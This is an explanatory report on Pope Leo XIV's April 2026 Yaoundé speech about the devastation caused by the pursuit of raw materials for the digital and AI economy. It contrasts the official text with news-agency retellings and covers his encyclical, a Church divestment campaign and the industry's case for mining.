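# Pope Leo XIV's criticism in Cameroon of mining for the AI boom (April 2026)

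## What the pope said in Yaoundé and what reporters added

On 17 April 2026 Pope Leo XIV addressed students and professors at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, the capital of Cameroon. He spoke mostly about universities, conscience and truth. In one sentence he said that the pursuit of raw materials and rare earths had brought environmental and social devastation to Africa. He then turned to artificial intelligence (AI), and towards the end he called corruption a scourge of the continent. News agencies reported these passages together and added background, so many readers saw a more detailed accusation, in which the AI boom runs on African cobalt, the hunt for minerals feeds a war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and foreign powers, above all China, profit from a corrupt mining industry. The published speech does not contain those details, which may be true but need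 separate evidence.

Leo, formerly Robert Francis Prevost of Chicago, was elected in May 2025 and is the first pope from the United States. Cameroon was the second stop on a trip from 13 to 23 April that also took him to Algeria, Angola and Equatorial Guinea. On the morning of the speech he celebrated Mass for about 120,000 people in Douala, Cameroon's economic capital, then flew back to Yaoundé.

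The Catholic bishops' conferences of Central Africa founded the university in 1989. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing ‘our very relationship’*, put its enrollment at about 5,000, citing students at the event, while O'Reilly (2026), in *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education*, reported more than 8,000 students on more than ten campuses. Mares, who covered the speech for the Catholic agency OSV News, also noted that some of the students come from the Democratic Republic of Congo, which later featured prominently in the agency reports.

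Leo's quarrel with US President Donald Trump shaped coverage of the remarks he made about AI on Friday 17 April. Leo had criticised the US-Israeli war with Iran, and Trump had called him "weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy". On Sunday 12 April Trump posted an AI-generated picture of himself as a Christ-like figure, which was removed the next day. On Thursday Leo said that "a handful of tyrants" were ravaging the world, as France 24 (2026) reported.

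### The minerals and the mines

Rare earths are a group of 17 metallic elements used in strong magnets, among other things. They end up in smartphones, semiconductors, electric vehicles and jet engines, according to *A top banker tried to sway Pope Leo XIV* (Biller and Winfield, 2026). Cobalt, a metal that is not a rare earth, goes mainly into rechargeable batteries and alloys. Most of the world's supply comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where companies extract it as a by-product of copper. Coltan, which also appears in the coverage, is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in small electronic components. Much of it comes from eastern Congo.

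People confuse rare earths with cobalt partly because governments list both as "critical minerals", meaning minerals they consider essential to their economies and at risk of short supply. Biller and Winfield explain that countries have listed dozens of these, including copper, cobalt, lithium, nickel and the 17 rare earths. The category is based on economic policy, so a mineral's inclusion indicates little about its chemistry or where it comes from.

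Mining in Africa takes two main forms. In industrial mining, companies with a state licence use heavy machinery. In artisanal mining, individuals or small groups dig with hand tools, often without a legal permit. Leo did not distinguish between them in Yaoundé.

### The address, passage by passage

The official English text, in the Holy See Press Office's *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2026), runs to sixteen paragraphs after the greeting, and mining comes up in the eighth. Before that, Leo describes the university as a community that searches for truth, and quotes two recent popes and the nineteenth-century theologian John Henry Newman. He mentions natural resources once in this part, without criticizing how they are extracted, to say that a nation's greatness "cannot be measured solely by the abundance" of them and that a society needs upright consciences to flourish.

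In the eighth paragraph, Leo says that the moral values that once guided community life are eroding in contemporary societies, "and therefore in Cameroon too", which he attributes partly to social change, economic pressure and political forces. He then says that Christians, "and especially young African Catholics", must not be afraid of "new things". That phrase is in quotation marks in the original, probably as a reference to *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Leo XIII's 1891 letter on labour and industry. Leo XIV adds that the university can form "pioneers of a new humanism" for the digital revolution.

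Leo then says that Africa knows well the alluring aspects of the digital revolution, and also "the darker side of the environmental and social devastation" that results from "the relentless pursuit of raw materials and rare earths".

Leo describes damage to both communities and land in Africa, and he presents it as the dark side of the digital revolution. He does not say who is pursuing the raw materials, and he names no country, company or mine. "Raw materials" is a broad term that covers cobalt, copper and coltan, and could cover oil and timber. A student from Congo could reasonably have taken it to include cobalt, even though Leo never used the word.

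Leo then told his listeners, "Do not look the other way," and called this a service to truth and to humanity. He warned that without "this demanding educational effort", people will mistake passive adaptation to "dominant paradigms" for competence. He was asking students and teachers to see clearly and teach honestly. He asked nothing here of mining companies, the governments that license them or the firms that buy the metal.

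Leo first mentioned AI at the start of the ninth paragraph, where he said his earlier points were even truer now that AI systems increasingly shape how people think and live. He wanted an education that can expose "the logic behind economics, embedded biases and forms of power". He argued that digital environments are "structured to persuade" and can make real encounters between people seem unnecessary. As a result, he said in the tenth paragraph, simulation becomes normal, people lose some of their capacity for discernment, and they retreat into bubbles where anyone different looks like a threat. He didn't mention hardware, electricity or metals in either paragraph. A month later he returned to AI at length in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a pope's formal teaching letter).

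It is a reasonable inference that the mining sentence is connected with the passage on AI. The two are in neighbouring paragraphs, and AI is part of the digital revolution whose dark side Leo had just described. In the middle of the AI passage, he also reminded the students that creation has "a body, a breath, a life", and quoted St Paul's line that it "groans and suffers". But Leo did not say that AI drives the demand for minerals, or how much of that demand it accounts for.

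The sentence on corruption comes in the fifteenth paragraph, where Leo asks the professors to practise the justice, integrity and spirit of service they hope to pass on to their students. "Africa, indeed, must be freed from the scourge of corruption," he says, adding that young people should learn this from their teachers' example. Mares reported spontaneous cheers and applause at this point. The six paragraphs between this line and the one on mining deal with AI, simulation, the duties of a Catholic university, emigration, the university's ties to the Church and spiritual formation. Leo was probably also thinking of corruption outside the university, since he had spoken earlier of preparing future public officials to act with integrity. But he did not mention mines, minerals or foreigners in connection with corruption.

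### From the address to the dispatches

Much of the world got its account of the speech from Agence France-Presse (AFP). One AFP dispatch ran in Nigeria as Channels TV's *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel ‘Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence’* (2026) and, with the same wording, in Kenya under AFP's name as The Standard's *Pope condemns use of AI to fuel conflict, fear* (2026). Another, by the AFP reporters Clement Melki and Guillaume Gerard, ran in South Africa as eNCA's *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*. Other outlets then wrote their own versions, and the two that depart furthest from the speech are Adeyiga's *Pope Warns of AI Risks, Mining Impact* (2026), for the broadcaster News Central TV, and The Sun Malaysia's *Pope warns AI risks conflict and violence amid Trump feud* (2026).

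| Claim | Holy See's English text | AFP, as carried by Channels TV and eNCA | Later retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pursuit of raw materials and rare earths devastates Africa's environment and society | Leo says it, in one sentence | Channels TV's text quotes him; the opening shortens it to rare earths | Adeyiga and The Sun Malaysia mention only rare earths |
| The mining serves AI | Leo links it to the digital revolution and turns to AI in the next paragraph | AFP adds that AI relies largely on cobalt for data servers | Adeyiga credits the pope with the point about data servers |
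| Competition for minerals fuels the war in Congo | Absent | AFP gives it as background | Adeyiga credits it to the pope |
| The mining industry is corrupt | Absent; Leo raises corruption in advice to professors | AFP presents the industry as the target of his remark | Adeyiga has him linking mineral competition to corruption |
| Foreign powers, China foremost, take the profit | Absent | AFP makes this part of the same target | The Sun Malaysia has him demanding an end to it |
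| Cobalt is a rare earth | Absent | Absent | Adeyiga |

The error of calling cobalt a rare earth is fairly easy to trace. AFP's opening sentence reduced "raw materials and rare earths" to the extraction of rare earths. A few paragraphs later, the article gave background on cobalt without explaining that it is a different kind of metal. Adeyiga, or an editor, combined the two and wrote of rare earth minerals "such as cobalt".

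AFP's reporters kept their background on cobalt and Congo separate from the pope's words. They gave it without quotation marks or attribution to Leo, next to a US Geological Survey figure for Congo's share of cobalt production. News agencies often do this, and a careful reader can tell whose statement it is. The News Central TV article attributed the same material to the pope, writing that he "pointed out" who profits and who suffers and "noted" what competition for minerals had done in Congo, though he did neither in this speech.

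AFP's own copy added an interpretation to Leo's remark about corruption. The dispatch on Channels TV's site quotes the line about the scourge of corruption and says in the same sentence that Leo was "taking aim at a graft-riddled mining industry" in which foreign powers reap the benefits. He was talking to professors about moral education and setting an example, but a reader can't know that without the full text. Melki and Gerard dropped the quotation and wrote that Leo had "demanded an end" to the corruption of the mining industry. The Sun Malaysia then dropped the corruption too, and wrote that he demanded an end to foreign powers reaping Africa's mining riches.

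AFP's account is wrong as a report of the university speech in Yaoundé, and its mention of China has no basis in the text, but it is partly defensible as a summary of Leo's views over the journey. AFP's reporters had been following him all week. The day before the speech, at a Mass in Bamenda, in western Cameroon, he condemned those who "in the name of profit" come to Africa "to exploit and plunder it", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. A journalist who had heard this would naturally take the word "corruption" in the Yaoundé speech as a reference to mining. The day after the speech, in Angola, Leo attacked a "logic of extractivism", meaning an economy that takes a place's resources and leaves its people the damage. Melki and Gerard's report places the university speech under a subheading with the word "plunder", which Leo used in Bamenda but not in Yaoundé.

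France 24's story, which drew on both AFP and Reuters, kept the lines on cobalt and Congo and made no claim about corruption in mining. It was therefore closer to the speech than most reports based on AFP's copy.

### Questions of wording

The phrase "relentless pursuit" is in the Holy See's English text, in AFP's report and in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Tells Catholic University Students in Cameroon to ‘Search for Truth’* (2026). The wording "frenzied race" has no traceable source, but it may be a translation from another language. The Holy See's official index, *Speeches 2026 April* (2026), lists the address in eight languages, including French and Italian. Either English phrase would be a fair translation of something like the French *course effrénée*, though this is only a guess. "Race" slightly changes the meaning because it suggests competition between powers or companies,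 and the official English sentence mentions neither.

AFP also quoted a sentence that is missing from the official English text. In it, Leo says that AI involves more than the use of new technologies, and speaks of "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation". The idea is certainly his, since the tenth paragraph begins with simulation becoming the norm, and the missing sentence would fit just before it. AFP may have taken the sentence from another language version, an advance copy or the speech as he delivered it.

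AFP's use of that sentence changes the argument. Its reporters followed it directly with "In this way, polarisation, conflict, fear and violence spread", so that simulation appears to produce violence by itself. In the official text, "in this way" refers to several steps in between, in which people lose discernment, their social ties close in on themselves, they feel threatened by anyone different, and they grow unused to dialogue. AFP's opening line goes further and says Leo warned against the use of AI to fan conflict, which suggests he was accusing someone of doing so on purpose. In the text he accuses no one and describes a gradual change in how people relate to one another and to the truth.

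In a smaller change, AFP's opening quoted Leo's phrase about mining, "environmental and social devastation", as "environmental devastation". The Channels TV version gives the full phrase further down, but Melki and Gerard's does not, so its readers don't learn that he was also speaking of harm to communities. The Channels TV version also has Leo saying that Africa "needs to be freed" from corruption, where the official text has "must be freed". The meaning is the same, but the different wording suggests that AFP was not working only from the Holy See's final English version.

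### What other newsrooms chose

Several reports left out the mining sentence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope urges Africa's youth to resist dual temptations of migration and corruption* gave the line on corruption nearly the opposite meaning from AFP's report. It described corruption within African countries that keeps them poor and drives away their most capable young people, who leave rather than fight it. The background it gave was Cameroon's politics. President Paul Biya, aged 93, has ruled since 1982 and won an eighth consecutive term in a disputed election in 2025. Two days before the university speech, Leo had called in front of Biya for an end to the "chains of corruption" in the country. The newspaper also reported that 57% of workers aged 18 to 35 are in informal employment, and that about a third of Cameroon's newly trained doctors leave the country.

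The Inquirer's interpretation fits the text better than AFP's, since Leo did ask the students to stay and serve their country, and did speak of future public officials. However, it still turns a remark about teachers into one about rulers. Africanews' *Pope urges youth to stay and fight corruption during Cameroon visit* (2026) gave a similar interpretation, although it placed the appeal at a Mass. O'Reilly, writing for the Catholic agency Rome Reports, stayed closest to what Leo said and put education at the centre of the fight against corruption. The Fox News report (2026) was mainly about migration, but it kept the corruption remark in context by also quoting the next sentence, on young people's years of formation.

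Catholic outlets mostly treated the address as one about truth and education. Mares led with AI and the human relationship with truth, and did not mention mining. *Leone XIV in Camerun* (Spuntoni, 2026), an Italian report, did not mention it either. It called the speech one of the most profound of the journey and quoted at length from its passages on conscience. Aleteia's *Africa, education, living in bubbles, and hope* (2026) stressed emigration and digital bubbles. Gussie's *'Form Leaders Dedicated to Serving the Common Good', Pope Leo XIV*, published by Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, opened with the university's task of training leaders. The National Catholic Register was an exception. It quoted the mining sentence in full, along with "Do not look the other way", but added nothing about cobalt to the passage.

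In Cameroon, Journal du Cameroun's *Pope Leo XIV in Cameroon* reported the mining passage, including the devastation caused by the global pursuit of raw materials, but left out the rare earths and did not mention cobalt, Congo or China. Cameroon Tribune's *Catholic University* emphasized responsibility and the common good, and the Diocese of Buea's *Fifth Day of Pope Leo XIV in Africa* (2026) emphasized "Uniting Heart and Intelligence". Africa Confidential's *How the Vatican is challenging Trump and the global elite* went further, calling the African tour as a whole an indictment of resource exploitation and elite corruption. That judgement also rests on the pope's speeches in Angola and elsewhere in Cameroon, and the university address alone would hardly support it.

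### The claims left to test

The speech and the reports together leave these claims open, and they do not all have the same author:

- The pursuit of raw materials and rare earths has devastated the environment and communities in Africa. This is the pope's claim, and he gave no places or figures for it.
- The mining belongs to the digital revolution. This too is the pope's. The more exact version, that the AI boom relies largely on cobalt to run data servers, is AFP's.
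- Competition for cobalt, copper, lithium and coltan has fuelled three decades of violence in eastern Congo. This is AFP's.
- Corruption is a scourge from which Africa must be free. This is the pope's. AFP's reporters applied it to mining, and it was they who said that foreign powers, with China in the lead, take the wealth while local people suffer.

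## The Church's case against the way Africa's minerals are taken

In his speech at the university in Yaoundé, Leo gave one sentence to raw materials and rare earths, and did not say who was doing the damage in Africa, why it was wrong or what anyone should do about it. He took up these questions in other speeches on the same journey, and again a month later in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Together the texts make a much stronger case than that one sentence. Leo objects to how people extract minerals and to who ends up with the money, but he does not call for an end to mining in any of them.

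### The other speeches of the journey

On 15 April Leo spoke at the presidential palace in Yaoundé before President Biya, other officials and foreign diplomats. He asked for transparency in the management of public resources and said that corruption disfigures authority and strips it of credibility. He also wanted hearts freed from "an idolatrous thirst for profit". The Holy See Press Office text of the speech does not mention mines or minerals, but public resources include whatever a state earns from its oil and minerals, so the demand for transparency covers mining revenue. *Pope Leo to the authorities in Cameroon* (2026), a report by the Catholic news agency Fides, also gave Cameroon's rank in Transparency International's corruption index, which was 142nd of 182 countries.

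Leo XIV was more direct the next day at the cathedral in Bamenda, in a region that has suffered years of separatist violence. In *Meeting for Peace with the Community of Bamenda* (2026), he said that those who rob the land of its resources generally "invest much of the profit in weapons", and so prolong destabilisation and death, but he gave no example.

The line about outsiders who exploit and plunder the continent comes from the Mass at Bamenda's airport that afternoon. In Leo XIV's *Holy Mass* (2026) it comes at the end of a list of problems, but newspapers usually quoted it alone, which makes him seem to blame only foreigners. Leo first named poverty and a food crisis, then "moral, social and political corruption, seen above all in the management of wealth", then failing schools and hospitals and the emigration of the young. He called these problems internal before adding the damage done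 from outside.

In Luanda, Angola's capital, on 18 April, Leo told President João Lourenço that people had too often looked to Angola's lands in order to take. He said that powerful interests lay claim to the country's material riches, "even within your own country". He blamed the "logic of extractivism" for suffering, deaths, and social and environmental disasters. According to the Holy See Press Office text, he added that this logic sustains a model of development that excludes people "while still presuming to impose itself as the only viable option". He was rejecting an argument often put to poor countries, that they must accept mining on the terms offered or stay poor. He offered the Church in Angola as "leaven in the dough" for a fairer society but did not describe any particular work with mining communities.

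Leo XIV discussed technology most in his speech in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 21 April. In *Meeting with the Authorities, Civil Society and the Diplomatic Corps* (2026), he said that rapid technological change had "accelerated speculation regarding raw materials", which seemed to him to overshadow the protection of creation, the rights of local communities, the dignity of labour and public health. He added that the exploitation of oil and mineral deposits often drives the spread of armed conflicts, with no regard for international law or the self-determination of peoples.

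The Associated Press (AP) report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Pope criticizes colonization of Africa's minerals as he arrives in Equatorial Guinea*, quotes Leo as referring to the "colonization" of oil and mineral deposits, but the official English text has "exploitation". Equatorial Guinea is a former Spanish colony, so these may be two translations of a Spanish speech, or Leo may have departed from his script. "Colonization" implies that foreigners are responsible, while "exploitation" could also describe a government that drains its own country's oil wealth, as human rights groups say has happened in Equatorial Guinea.

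### What the encyclical added

The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* is dated 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*. Most of it deals with truth, education, work, freedom and war. Leo discusses minerals in only a few of its numbered paragraphs, but there he sets out principles and remedies that his speeches in Africa lack.

In paragraph 84, Leo writes that an advance is not true progress if it makes some people better off by degrading ecosystems, shifting burdens onto the most disadvantaged communities, or worsening conditions for future generations. In paragraph 83, he applies the same idea to whole regions, which he says no one should relegate to "subordinate roles". A country that exports ore and imports everything made from it would be an obvious example, though Leo does not give one.

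Paragraph 173 states the link between AI and mining that the Yaoundé speech only suggested. "Nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical," Leo writes. He says each quick answer from an AI system depends on natural resources, energy infrastructure and people. Some of these people label data and moderate disturbing content for low pay. Others do the "even harsher work" of extracting the resources for AI's devices and microprocessors. In some regions, he says, children and adolescents crush the materials from which rare earths are extracted, and their bodies are "scarred, injured and worn down" so that computing can continue. He names no region, cites no source and again does not mention cobalt. Whether children mine rare earths needs separate evidence.

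In paragraph 178, Leo uses "rare earths" as a metaphor for data, so the paragraph is not evidence about mines. He says companies and researchers collect health records, genetic maps and population data from fragile regions, often in the name of aid. He calls these data the new "rare earths" of power because those who hold them can steer investment and decide who gets medicine. The comparison still shows how he thinks about minerals, since he assumes that readers already associate rare earths with outsiders who take something valuable and keep control of it.

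Leo makes his practical demands in paragraph 179. He wants the technology industry's supply chains to become more transparent, so that no company gains an advantage from hidden exploitation. He asks companies and investors to adopt clear criteria for due diligence, which means checking suppliers for abuses and acting to deal with them. He says their priorities should include protecting workers, fighting forced labour and assessing the social effects of businesses built on data. He also wants digital platforms to cooperate with authorities against human traffickers.

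The list is short and does not mention polluted rivers, royalties, bribes or the terms of mining contracts, all of which matter in copper and cobalt mining. Leo does say in paragraph 67 that regulation of the goods of creation should respect the environment, avoid waste and prevent new forms of exploitation, but he does not say who should regulate or how.

### The argument step by step

Leo never lays out his reasoning on minerals in one place. Put together from the speeches and the encyclical, it runs roughly like this:

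1. God gave the goods of the earth to everyone. (Moral)
2. Those who bear the costs of extracting these goods should share in the benefits, and no one may push the costs onto the poorest. (Moral)
3. Buyers and investors who profit from hidden harm share responsibility for it. (Moral)
4. Mining in Africa imposes heavy costs on the people near it, who receive little of the wealth. (Factual)
5. The digital economy, AI included, depends on such mining, and its buyers and investors profit from harm that stays out of sight. (Factual)
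6. So the present way of taking Africa's minerals is unjust, and buyers and investors have a duty to help change it, along with the governments concerned. (Conclusion)

The first premise is the universal destination of goods, the principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone. It is an old part of Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on economic, political and social life. In paragraphs 65 and 66 of the Vatican text, Leo applies it to soil, water, air and natural resources, and says that private property is legitimate but always subordinate to it. On this view, a company with a valid mining licence still has to answer for how it uses the deposit. A reader who does not believe in God can reach a similar position, for example by noting that nobody made the ore or earned the right to be born above it.

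The principle is hard to apply because "everyone" includes the villagers next to the mine, the country's other citizens, and people abroad who need batteries and computers. A foreign buyer could cite it against a government that restricts exports. Leo also defends the rights of peoples and, in Malabo, their self-determination, which partly answers this objection by giving producing countries a say over their own deposits. But he offers no rule for dividing the proceeds between a mining district, its national treasury and the rest of the world.

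The case against mining as it is now practised rests mainly on the second premise, which would still permit some mining. If a company cleans up its waste, pays properly for land, and leaves the neighbouring towns with jobs, water and schools they would not otherwise have had, it has shifted no burdens onto the poor. That mine could operate under Leo's test, and the disagreement with the industry would be about how many such mines exist.

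The third premise matters most for technology companies, and Leo states it less plainly than the other two. In paragraph 175 he calls those who tolerate human trafficking "complicit", and in paragraph 170 he says that people who design or finance addictive online services bear moral responsibility for them. On minerals, he writes in paragraph 173 that it is not enough to celebrate innovation built on a "chain of exploitation that remains deliberately hidden". This comes close to calling companies that buy the metal complicit, and he seems to expect readers to draw that conclusion.

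Leo borrows from John Paul II the idea of "structures of sin", economic and cultural systems that produce injustice almost automatically, without any one person intending it. This explains how harm can persist when every buyer is small and none is malicious, but it makes it harder to decide how much blame falls on a firm that buys a few grams of metal after it has passed through a trader, a smelter and a component maker. Due diligence avoids part of this problem, because a company can have a duty to find out what happens at its suppliers' mines before anyone has settled how much of the guilt it bears.

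One factual premise could be false while the others are true. If AI turned out to use very little African metal, AI companies would bear less responsibility, but people living beside a polluted river would have the same complaint, and more of it would be directed at makers of cars and phones. The argument doesn't depend on the factual claims made in Bamenda and Malabo about minerals, weapons and war. If those claims are true, the harms in the fourth premise include deaths in fighting, and the duty of buyers becomes more urgent.

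### Earlier teaching on mining

Most of this argument predates Leo. In *Laudato Si’*, his encyclical on the environment, Francis (2015) rejected the idea that the Bible gives humanity absolute dominion over nature. He said each community may take what it needs to live on but must protect the earth for later generations. When people see nature only as a source of profit, he wrote, resources go to "the first comer or the most powerful".

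In paragraph 51 of the same encyclical, which EcoEquity's *Laudato Si’* (2015) reproduces, Francis argued that the global north owes the south an "ecological debt", built up through unequal trade and the long, disproportionate use of natural resources. He said that exports of raw materials to the industrialised north had done local harm, such as mercury pollution from gold mining and sulphur dioxide pollution from copper mining. These pollutants can be measured, which makes his criticism more specific than anything Leo said about mining in Africa. REPAM's *In God’s Plan, It’s Not Earth vs Humanity* (2016) records that Cardinal Peter Turkson, who spoke for the Vatican's justice and peace office, discussed the encyclical and large-scale mining investment at a conference in Zambia that the country's bishops sponsored in April 2016.

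The nearest model for Leo's African speeches is the one Francis gave in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, on 31 January 2023. Francis (2023), in *Meeting with Authorities, Civil Society and the Diplomatic Corps*, said that political exploitation had given way to an equally enslaving "economic colonialism". He said Congo had been "massively plundered" and had not benefited adequately from its immense resources. He told the world to take its hands off Congo and off Africa, which was "not a mine to be stripped". He also said that many children die in servile labour in the mines, and that richer countries often close their eyes to what happens there. Leo made a similar point in Yaoundé when he said "Do not look the other way". AP, reporting from Bamenda in Newsday, likened Leo's line about plunder to the Kinshasa speech.

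Francis also criticised Congo's own rulers. He warned them against seeking quick profit, asked for free and credible elections, and quoted St Augustine, who asked what states without justice are "if not a great confederacy of thieves". In Bamenda and Luanda, Leo likewise accuses both outsiders and the people in charge at home.

Leo had raised the issue of minerals before he went to Africa, when he met grassroots groups of poor and excluded people at the Vatican on 23 October 2025. In his *Address to Participants in the World Meeting of Popular Movements* (2025), he said he had chosen his name partly because of *Rerum Novarum*. America, a Jesuit magazine, reported that he counted conflict minerals among the new social ills the Church must address, along with opioids and online gambling. The Italian Catholic agency SIR noted that he had used the word "coltan" in a speech for the first time.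 Since he had named a Congolese mineral six months before he spoke of "raw materials" in Yaoundé, his vagueness there was probably deliberate.

Leo had also lived for years in Peru, one of the world's largest copper producers, where disputes between mines and farming communities are common. He was a missionary there for most of the period from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, and bishop of Chiclayo, in the north, from 2015 to 2023. That experience may well have shaped his views, but he did not mention Peru in any of these African speeches, and Pope Francis had already made most of the same arguments.

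### The call to withdraw money from mining

On 20 March 2026, a little over three weeks before the journey, Church organisations turned the criticism into a financial campaign by launching the Platform for Divestment from Mining at the Holy See Press Office. Divestment here means selling investments in the industry, or refusing to hold them, on moral grounds. The press office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2026) listed Cardinal Fabio Baggio, undersecretary of the Vatican department for human development, and speakers from Guatemala, Brazil and Peru.

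The mining divestment campaign that headlines attributed to the Vatican was only partly the Vatican's. Associated Press' *Vatican launches campaign to encourage divestment from mining industries* (2026) traced the idea to the Churches and Mining Network, a group of Catholics and other Christians that is most active in Latin America. McLellan (2026) named CIDSE, an international association of Catholic development agencies, as the organiser. The Vatican provided its press room and the help of a cardinal, and about 40 faith-based organisations took part.

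CIDSE's *Platform for Divestment from Mining* (2026) proposes that churches and religious bodies take their money out of mines that damage the environment or treat people unjustly, above all in poorer countries. It also promotes ethical guidelines for their finances. Its stated purpose is to keep churches from being "complicit" in rights violations through the funds and banks they invest in. The platform states the third premise of Leo's argument outright and applies it to investors.

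Members can compare their policies, but the organisers set no target for how much money to divest, according to Religion News Service's *Vatican calls for divestment from mining, citing harm to poor communities* (2026). The report puts the combined portfolio of Catholic investors who had attended Vatican-backed meetings on ethical investing at an estimated $1.75 trillion, but does not give the share in mining. When a reporter asked whether the Vatican itself had held mining shares, Baggio said he did not know, adding that in such campaigns one must "also look in one's home".

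The best evidence at the launch came from Guatemala. Cardinal Álvaro Ramazzini was bishop of San Marcos when Marlin, a Canadian-owned gold and silver mine, opened there in 2004. Indigenous communities said that nobody had consulted them. Protests followed in 2005, and one person died when security forces opened fire. Religion News Service noted reports of water depletion, contamination risks and damage to farming near the mine, which closed in 2017. Ramazzini said that the local government got 3% of the profits and that local people stayed as poor as before. He accepted that the company had acted within the law, but said that "what is legal does not always correspond to what is just". If his figures are right, Marlin fails Leo's test in paragraph 84.

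Yolanda Flores, a leader of the Aymara people in Peru, spoke of heavy metals in the water around Lake Titicaca and said she might be poisoning her children by giving them water to drink. Her testimony and Ramazzini's are serious, but neither concerns Africa, and gold and silver mines are not what people usually mean by mining for AI. The testimonies support the general claim that legal mines can leave their neighbours worse off, but that still has to be shown for the mines in Congo or Zambia.

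Speakers at the launch also differed on what was wrong with mining. According to Adibuah's *Vatican urges Catholic organizations to divest from mining sector* (2026), Baggio conceded that the modern world needs minerals but objected that companies too often extract them without listening to local communities. Bishop Vicente Ferreira of Brazil called mining "the central pillar sustaining the unrestrained pursuit of profit" and attacked "green capitalism", meaning mining presented as clean energy. A company could in principle meet Baggio's complaint, but Ferreira's would probably remain after any reform of the industry. In *The Vatican promotes a platform to divest from mining* (2026), InfoVaticana, an outlet critical of the campaign, interpreted it as a challenge to the whole extractive model and wrote of "so-called" ethical coherence.

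Divestment is also in tension with Leo's later advice. In paragraph 179 he asks investors to check what happens in their supply chains, but investors who have sold their shares can no longer press a company as owners, and the buyers may care less. Selling can still keep a church from profiting from mining it objects to, and a large enough campaign might embarrass companies or raise their borrowing costs. But an owner who asks hard questions could well help people living near a mine more.

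### Should a pope speak about this at all?

In the week of the journey, US Vice President JD Vance suggested that the pope should say less about public affairs. He was responding to Leo's dispute with Trump over the war with Iran, not to anything about minerals. Fox News quoted him as saying on Monday 13 April that "in some cases" the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave American public policy to the president. Some reports left out "in some cases". Barrow and Megnien (2026) reported in *Vance says Pope Leo should 'be careful' when talking about religion* that he softened the point the next day in Georgia. He welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed with them, but still wanted the pope to be careful when mixing theology with world affairs.

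The objection is relevant to minerals because Leo's speeches touch on American policy. The Trump administration has been competing with China for African minerals, and has signed a partnership that would give US companies access to deposits in Congo. Whether that deal helps or harms the Congolese depends on prices, contracts, security and much else that a pope has no special training to judge. Elected politicians, unlike the pope, are accountable for such decisions.

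As a rule about which subjects the pope may address, though, Vance's line allows most of Leo's criticism. Who should bear the burdens of a mine, and whether a buyer may profit from a child's injury, are moral questions in any ordinary sense. Leo drew a similar line himself in Malabo. He quoted an earlier address in which he had said that Augustine's *City of God* "does not propose a political program", and he described the Church's task as offering moral criteria while respecting the autonomy of governments.

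The objection is stronger against Leo's statements of fact. His office gives him no authority on whether those who rob Cameroon's land put their profits into weapons, or on how many wars begin over mineral deposits. Catholics who accept all his moral premises can doubt these claims without disloyalty. The Church does have priests and bishops in many mining districts, and they see things that analysts in London or Washington miss. Its leaders therefore have reason to speak about conditions there, but their claims need the same checking as anyone else's.

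### Few names and few remedies

Critics can also complain that Leo denounces plunder without saying who the plunderers are. He refers to "those who" come in the name of profit in Bamenda and to "powerful interests" in Luanda, but names no company, foreign government or deal in any of the speeches. Vague accusations are safe to make, and a mining executive can agree with them while assuming they refer to someone else.

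The omission was most obvious in Malabo. President Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. Oil makes up almost half of the economy and more than 90% of exports, yet more than half of the population lives in poverty. Court cases in France and Spain have documented how oil money enriched the ruling family. Leo mentioned none of this when he spoke of "the pursuit of unjust wealth" in Obiang's presence. An exiled opposition group had written to him that the president's family had captured the country, according to AsiaNews' *In Malabo, Pope Leo XIV calls for courage ‘to pursue countercurrent politics'* (2026). In Cameroon, some clergy had feared that the visit would improve Biya's image, according to an AFP report in Modern Ghana.

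Tutu Alicante, who runs the rights group EG Justice from the United States, offered a harsher explanation in an AP report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that Church leaders in Equatorial Guinea are closely tied to the government, partly out of fear and partly because they benefit financially. Fortunatus Nwachukwu, a senior official in the Vatican's missionary office, replied that the Church should neither go to war with the government nor "swallow everything as if it were normal". The Church has schools, clinics and parishes in these countries, and its local priests have to live with the consequences of what the pope says there. This is a good reason for tact towards an authoritarian host, but it does less to explain why Leo named no mining company or foreign buyer, since most of them could do the Church little harm.

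The criticism about remedies applies more to Leo's speeches than to his encyclical. In Africa he asked for conversion, integrity, dialogue and courage, which few would oppose but which are hard to enforce. In paragraph 179 of the encyclical he is more practical, asking for supply-chain transparency and due diligence, which a regulator or an investor can require. But both are tasks for companies and investors, most of them in richer countries. An African minister would find little guidance on what royalty to charge, whether to publish contracts, or whether to require companies to refine ore before exporting it.

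## The case for mining with safeguards and local processing

On 19 June 2026, two months after Leo's African journey, Ilan Goldfajn made the case for mining to him in private at the Vatican. Goldfajn heads the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments and companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. He argued that companies can extract rare earths without repeating the mistakes of the past, according to *The pope knows Peru’s mines firsthand* (Biller and Winfield, 2026). He called the minerals "a unique opportunity for the region" if countries keep to proper labour and environmental standards, govern the industry well and add value locally rather than only exporting ore.

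Goldfajn has an interest in the answer, because his bank has a pipeline of critical mineral projects worth roughly $4 billion, mostly in Chile, Argentina and Brazil. Private companies account for three-quarters of it. He had come to Rome partly to present rare earths at a finance conference, hoping to attract European investors. A development bank can at least write safeguards into its loans and stop paying out when a borrower ignores them. But that only works for projects it finances, and Goldfajn's bank doesn't lend in Africa.

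A group of leading mining executives had met Leo in January. The only account of that meeting is second-hand, from Goldfajn, who said the executives had told him it was "very constructive". The Vatican gave no account of Goldfajn's own meeting with Leo. Neither meeting seems to have changed the pope's views much. The divestment campaign began at the Vatican two months after the executives' visit, and on the day he met Goldfajn, Leo told another audience that people who seek profit at all costs plunder the earth "at the expense of the most vulnerable".

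The industry also has a practical reason to seek the pope's support. Bryan Harris, a consultant who advises mining companies in Latin America, told Biller and Winfield that dioceses and parishes are often the base of local opposition to mines, so the pope has considerable influence over whether a company meets hostility or cooperation.

### Cardinal Turkson on technology

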